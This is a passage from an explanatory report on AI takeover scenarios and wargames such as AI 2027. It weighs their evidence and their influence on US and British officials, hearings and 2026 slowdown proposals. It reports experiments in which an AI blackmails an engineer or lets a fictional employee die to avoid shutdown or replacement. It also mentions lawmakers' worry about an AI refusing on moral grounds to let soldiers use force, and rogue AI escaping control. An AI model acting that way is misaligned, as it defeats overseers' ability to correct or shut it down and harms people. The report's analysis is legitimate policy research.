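Role-play is therefore most credible for the parts of an AI exercise that resemble Green's disputes, such as whether a company will accept a pause that its government demands, or whether China will sign if the United States refuses inspections. If several groups reached the same answer to one of these questions, it would be worth an official's attention. No comparable evidence supports relying on groups that agree an AI would escape or would persuade a general.

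Even the human decisions in a game become unreliable when the game is long. If players get each decision right 62 per cent of the time, they will get every decision right in a five-decision story about 9 per cent of the time (0.62⁵).

### Calls for controlled wargames

Exercises could still show how changing one assumption affects the outcome, if organisers run enough of them. Suppose the AI takes over in half of all games, but in three quarters when takeoff is twice as fast. By the usual statistical standard, organisers would need about 58 games of each version, or 116 in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The AI Futures Project had run only about 100 games of all kinds by July 2026. The 43-game study of Intelligence Rising would also have been too small for this comparison, had its organisers attempted it.

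The War on the Rocks essay on AI and escalation calls for researchers to use language models in properly controlled wargames, because the models can play hundreds of games in a few hours. But the early results conflict. Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations, while the border dispute described in the essay ended in nuclear strikes in only one of its three versions. The setups differed in that Payne's models had set goals and chose from a menu of moves, but the organisers of the border-dispute game do not know which difference mattered.

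More runs of the same model would not settle it, because the average would become more precise but keep the same bias. The essay compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. It proposes varying the model, the developer and the instructions, then checking the results against something outside the models. Disputes like Green's could serve as that check if they ended too recently to be in the models' training data. Even then, accurate predictions would show only that a model can play the part of people.

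### Do stories of catastrophe distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics of AI takeover scenarios often say. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later studies also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

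The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in every group rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this effect did not appear in the larger third study.

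So the experiments give little support to the fear of distraction among the public. Distraction may be a bigger problem in government, which the experiments did not test. A committee with one free afternoon has to choose between a hearing on rogue AI and one on biased hiring software, whereas a person can worry about both. Reading five headlines is also a much less intense experience than reading AI 2027 or playing the President for four hours.

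Worry does not always lead to action, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include a researcher from CFG, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They draw on opinion research and their own tests of campaign messages. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and see little in such stories that relates to their own lives. They say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a headline can raise someone's estimate of a danger without giving them a reason to act on it.

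No published experiment appears to have compared officials randomly assigned to read an AI takeover scenario or play in an exercise with colleagues who got the same facts in an ordinary briefing.

### Practices for writers and organisers

Some of the habits that people recommend for scenarios and exercises have experimental support, though none of it comes from AI takeover:

| Practice | Evidence | What remains untested |
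|---|---|---|
| Ask for probabilities as "how many in 100", for the story and for the broad outcome | Errors fell from 65 to 11 per cent in the health survey | Events with no past cases to count |
| Ask readers why the story could be wrong | Reasons against a prediction affect confidence more than reasons for it | Long scenarios |
| Write rival stories | More robust or flexible choices in fisheries and transport | Decisions with little time to adapt |
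| Have several groups act out a decision | Best method in all eight of Green's disputes | Any role that is not human |
| Mark which details matter | None | Everything |
| Publish the odds a facilitator used | None | Everything |

Rival scenarios probably need to be written with equal care. If one is a gripping account of takeover and the other is two dull pages in which progress slows, readers will remember the first. People who expect progress to slow are best placed to write the second.

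The arithmetic of ten steps is a direct reason to mark the details that matter, but the marks may not change how readers judge a scenario. Dark Winter's caveats got lost in retellings. An organiser could test the marks cheaply by giving half of a group of congressional staffers a scenario with its three necessary steps marked, giving the other half the same text unmarked, and asking everyone for the chance of that story and the chance of takeover by any route. If fewer readers of the marked version rated the story as more likely than takeover by any route, the marks would be worth adding.

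## What officials and AI company staff did after reading or playing

Experiments can show that a scenario shifts people's opinions within a morning, but not whether officials later act on it. According to public records, several people knew of AI takeover scenarios, and at least one used such a scenario to question a government. One exercise probably changed a written plan, but it dealt with cyberattacks on AI systems, not AI escaping control. Nobody appears to have traced a law to a takeover scenario or exercise.

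These scenarios and exercises probably influenced officials more than the record shows, because officials seldom explain in public what changed their minds. Jake Sullivan, for example, would not say how his White House exercises on AGI ended.

### What Vice President Vance said

In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), published on 15 May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat questioned Kokotajlo about his forecast. Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in an interview, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance had not listened to the Kokotajlo interview. He didn't name the paper but almost certainly meant AI 2027.

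Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

By his own account, Vice President Vance had read AI 2027 within about seven weeks of its publication. Rodriguez and Cox mention him among its millions of readers in their introduction to a podcast about Plan A. Vance did not say that the scenario had persuaded him of anything, and nobody recorded what he thought before he read it.

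Two readers of AI 2027 later argued online about Vance's answer to Douthat's question about a pause. One thought it proved that the scenario had completely failed, because Vance had read a warning about AI and focused on China. The other called it a big accomplishment that a vice president had not immediately dismissed a pause. Both probably attribute too much to AI 2027, because Douthat was the one who brought up the pause, and American politicians were worrying about Chinese AI long before the scenario was published in April 2025.

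### Other readers, and other sources of the same ideas

According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords cited the risks highlighted by "analyses such as AI 2027" and asked how the government was preparing. The minister pointed to the AI Security Institute, which the government had set up in 2023, and did not offer a new policy.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (June 2025) described AI 2027 as "widely read inside the AI companies", but gave no numbers or examples of what readers did next. Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also played the exercise.

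Other British politicians came to similar fears through other influences. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). The peer recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI stops anyone from switching it off, and traced a lifelong interest in the subject to a book. Three weeks later Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). By July more than 125 British lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). Crediting AI 2027 with this support would require separating its effect from that of the campaigners.

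A slide by Wagstaff (2026) on recent federal legislation lists an "AI Futures Steering Committee" that the 2026 US defence act created to deal with risk. Despite the similar name, no evidence connects the committee to the AI Futures Project.

### The June 2025 hearing on AI and China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing on 25 June 2025, 12 weeks after AI 2027 came out. Nobody who spoke named AI 2027, any other written scenario or any exercise. Four of the 14 members who spoke did raise ideas that belong to the takeover argument:

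| Member | Idea | Where the member took it |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | A rogue AI army breaks loose from human control | A warning about Chinese AGI, and a planned bill on safe AGI |
| Neal Dunn | An AI blackmails an engineer to avoid being turned off | A question about hidden behaviour in Chinese AI |
| Nathaniel Moran | AI does its own research in ways people can't always control | How America can use such AI and keep it from China |
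| Jill Tokuda | Any country, including the US, loses control of its AI | A request for written answers |

Krishnamoorthi illustrated the danger with a clip from *The Matrix* and asked about an Anthropic experiment in which an AI let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Dunn had read about the blackmail experiment in a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, one of the witnesses. These sources explain much of what the members said, so AI 2027 need not have influenced those remarks.

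Moran came closest to AI 2027's plot when he said that AI would soon conduct its own research and development. He didn't give a source. Clark replied that if an AI occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor. When Moran asked for a line that the Chinese must not cross, another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, said the "very clear red line" was an AI that can build its successors. That line applies to any laboratory, not only Chinese ones. Moran agreed, then said America had to win the race.

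At the hearing, Dunn asked Clark whether he should worry about the blackmail. Clark said no, because American companies publish such findings, and added that the severe risks could come from Chinese models. Dunn replied that he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better". Dusty Johnson thought the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many members and concluded, "We have got to win." He then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, answered "Absolutely", while Clark compared safety to seat belts, which help to sell cars.

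Ritchie Torres compared the race for superintelligence to the Manhattan Project but did not mention that anyone might lose control of the AI. At the start, Beall had distinguished the race against China for commercial and military advantage from a race of "humanity against time" to avoid losing control of superintelligence. He proposed a classified government programme to measure the risk of losing control, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent. Few members followed up on either proposal.

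That day, Krishnamoorthi and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, also introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that week. Krishnamoorthi was still drafting his bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values, but he said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe.

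### Do race stories encourage racing?

Critics of AI 2027 say that stories like it make this reaction more likely. Show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* include the complaint that AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help bring it about by describing it.

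A scenario could help cause the race it describes even if no one misreads it. An American official who reads that China will steal a leading model and try to overtake the United States might support faster development and more secrecy. Chinese officials might then see an American crash programme and start their own. The American official could cite China's programme as proof that the story was right, even if China had no such plan at the beginning.

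One critic objects to the plot. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, and only America's can turn out well, so a reader may conclude that keeping AI safe and keeping America ahead are the same thing. The hopeful ending adds to this impression, because in it the President effectively shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. A hawkish official could reasonably infer that a country has to get well ahead before it can safely slow down.

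AI 2027 answers this criticism in a footnote, which denies mixing prediction with recommendation and says its writers hope the events won't happen. The footnote makes their intent clear but doesn't show what effect the story has on readers. Kokotajlo has also said that the scenario depicts an incompetent government influenced by corporate lobbyists, not what a competent one would do. The plot is a better defence, because in the race ending the United States stays ahead of China and the AI kills everyone anyway. A reader who finishes the story therefore has little reason to think that winning is enough.

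Kokotajlo also stands by the forecast. When 80,000 Hours asked whether China could steal a leading model, he called it "quite plausible", because this type of industrial espionage happens all the time. A forecaster who expects a theft can't leave it out for a better effect on readers, but someone writing for officials can still choose what to present alongside it.

The idea of an AI race also predates AI 2027. Seth Moulton told the June hearing that he had warned of an "AI arms race" in the Boston Globe two years earlier, and the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022. AI 2027 therefore didn't start the race, though it could still have made matters worse. The critics would have a much stronger case if they could name an official who became keener on racing after reading it. Vance's answer doesn't show that he did, because it also fits a view he may have held for years.

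In his answer, he compared an American pause with no pause and didn't consider a pause that both countries could verify. *Plan A* describes that option, but it came out 15 months after AI 2027, so early readers got a detailed account of the race without an equally detailed way out of it. A briefer who uses AI 2027 today can present *Plan A* alongside it.

### A quiet roundtable in April 2026

In April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes lawmakers meeting with AI executives, academics and people who use AI in large companies. The article quotes members at length, so the meeting was not secret. Carrier Management (2026) ran the same story on 22 April.

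Eric Burlison, a Republican, opened by praising a company that used AI to automate its factories. Members then raised various worries, including federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography, and an AI that might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force. Many were uneasy about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had limited it to selected customers. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

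Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill people but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Beall, who had testified the previous June, warned that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't act. SecurityWeek mentions no scenario or exercise and reports no measure that came out of the meeting. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would put "common sense guardrails" in place.

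Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of another House committee on their newest hacking-capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). By then briefers could describe existing models, so they had less need for scenarios about future ones.

### An exercise that fed into a plan

The clearest practical result came from an exercise that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts from the US government, foreign governments and companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Palantir spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system. CISA kept the details of the simulated attack secret. An official told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to call at each company in an emergency, and helped the companies work out whom to call in government.

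CISA planned to use the lessons from the exercise in a playbook for AI security incidents, and to hold a second exercise before finishing it. It published the playbook in January 2025. The agency already intended to write one, so the exercise can be credited with some of the contents but not with the decision to write it. A contact list is a modest result, but it would have helped RAND's players in Robot Insurgency, and it would be useful whether criminals or a rogue AI caused the emergency.

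### Planning for safety and planning for reputation

In October 2026, Axios reported on the companies' own exercises about the revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. These exercises are much harder to judge. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. According to the reprint in Ya Libnan, the planning focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after the first disaster.

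Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* repeat the story, but both rely on Axios, so the three articles amount to one source. They also differ on an important detail, the timing of outreach to Congress. Tom's Hardware describes plans to educate Congress after an incident, while Digital Trends describes preparations to brief it before anger leads to a law.

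A company can plan to limit the harm from an accident, or to limit what the accident costs the company. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a preparation would still be worth making if the public never heard about the accident. The questions below are invented:

| Question for the players | What the answer mainly protects |
|---|---|
| How fast can staff cut the model off from the internet? | The public |
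| Which hospitals lose a service if they do? | The public |
| Who warns the authorities, and how soon? | Both |
| Which new laws could the company live with? | The company, and perhaps the public |
| What should the chief executive say on television? | The company |

Most of what Axios describes belongs near the bottom of this table. But lobbying can also make people safer. Some politicians in both parties and some of the industry support a mandatory kill switch for advanced AI, although experts question whether anyone could turn off every AI system. If a company used its exercise to find out what a workable switch requires, and told Congress, the public would benefit too.

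OpenAI has said that its "preparedness exercises" cover a range of scenarios, but this doesn't establish which kind of exercises they are. To tell, outsiders would need to see an after-action report, or at least a list of what the company changed afterwards. CISA kept its simulated attack secret but still told a reporter what it had learned, and a company could do the same.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

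In February 2026, ten months after AI 2027 appeared, Axios wrote in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". That was one outlet's impression, and the June 2025 hearing suggests it was slightly overstated. By September, senators from both parties were calling for action.

Real events explain much of this change. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August that disclosures of models going rogue had turned companies' manifestos from "thought exercises" into an urgent fight over policy. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Then the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning of extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell",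 and that a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) said the resignation had "jolted awake" some lawmakers.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the speakers as the scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the researchers Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. They shared an hour in a conventional briefing, which was much shorter than any of the exercises.

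Scenarios may still have prepared some of these politicians to take the incidents seriously, much as Dark Winter may have directed attention to smallpox before the anthrax letters arrived, but the timing isn't enough to tell. No law had resulted by September. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) mentions a Stop Rogue AI Act among the proposals before Congress but finds no mandatory national framework for AI companies.

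In July more than 1,200 staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes two OpenAI signatories on their reasons. Leo Gao compared an "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project. Both ideas are prominent in AI 2027 but much older than it.

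Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The committee in AI 2027 faces a similar decision over Agent-4. Nobody appears to have documented a link between any scenario or exercise and either the plan or the staff statement.

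The resemblance is weak evidence because Amodei had other ways to reach the same idea. Clark, Amodei's colleague, had given Congress the reason for it in June 2025, and cited Anthropic's own experiments. Suppose that someone starts with a 30 per cent belief that AI 2027 influenced the plan. If it did, there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan would include such a wait, and if it didn't, a 60 per cent chance, because the idea was common by then. All these numbers are invented. On seeing the wait, the person should raise the 30 per cent to

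(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39 per cent.

A direct acknowledgement would be much stronger evidence of influence. If 30 per cent of influenced authors would credit the scenario, and only 1 per cent of other authors would, an acknowledgement would raise the probability of influence from 30 per cent to about 93 per cent. The lack of one would lower it only to about 23 per cent, because most influenced authors would not credit the scenario.

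The AI Futures Project could look for better evidence in its own records. It knows which company employees have played its exercise and could check how many of them signed the July statement. A high share alone would not show that the exercise influenced them, since people who choose to play are probably already worried about AI takeover. It would be fairer to compare their signing rate with that of colleagues who asked for a place and didn't get one.
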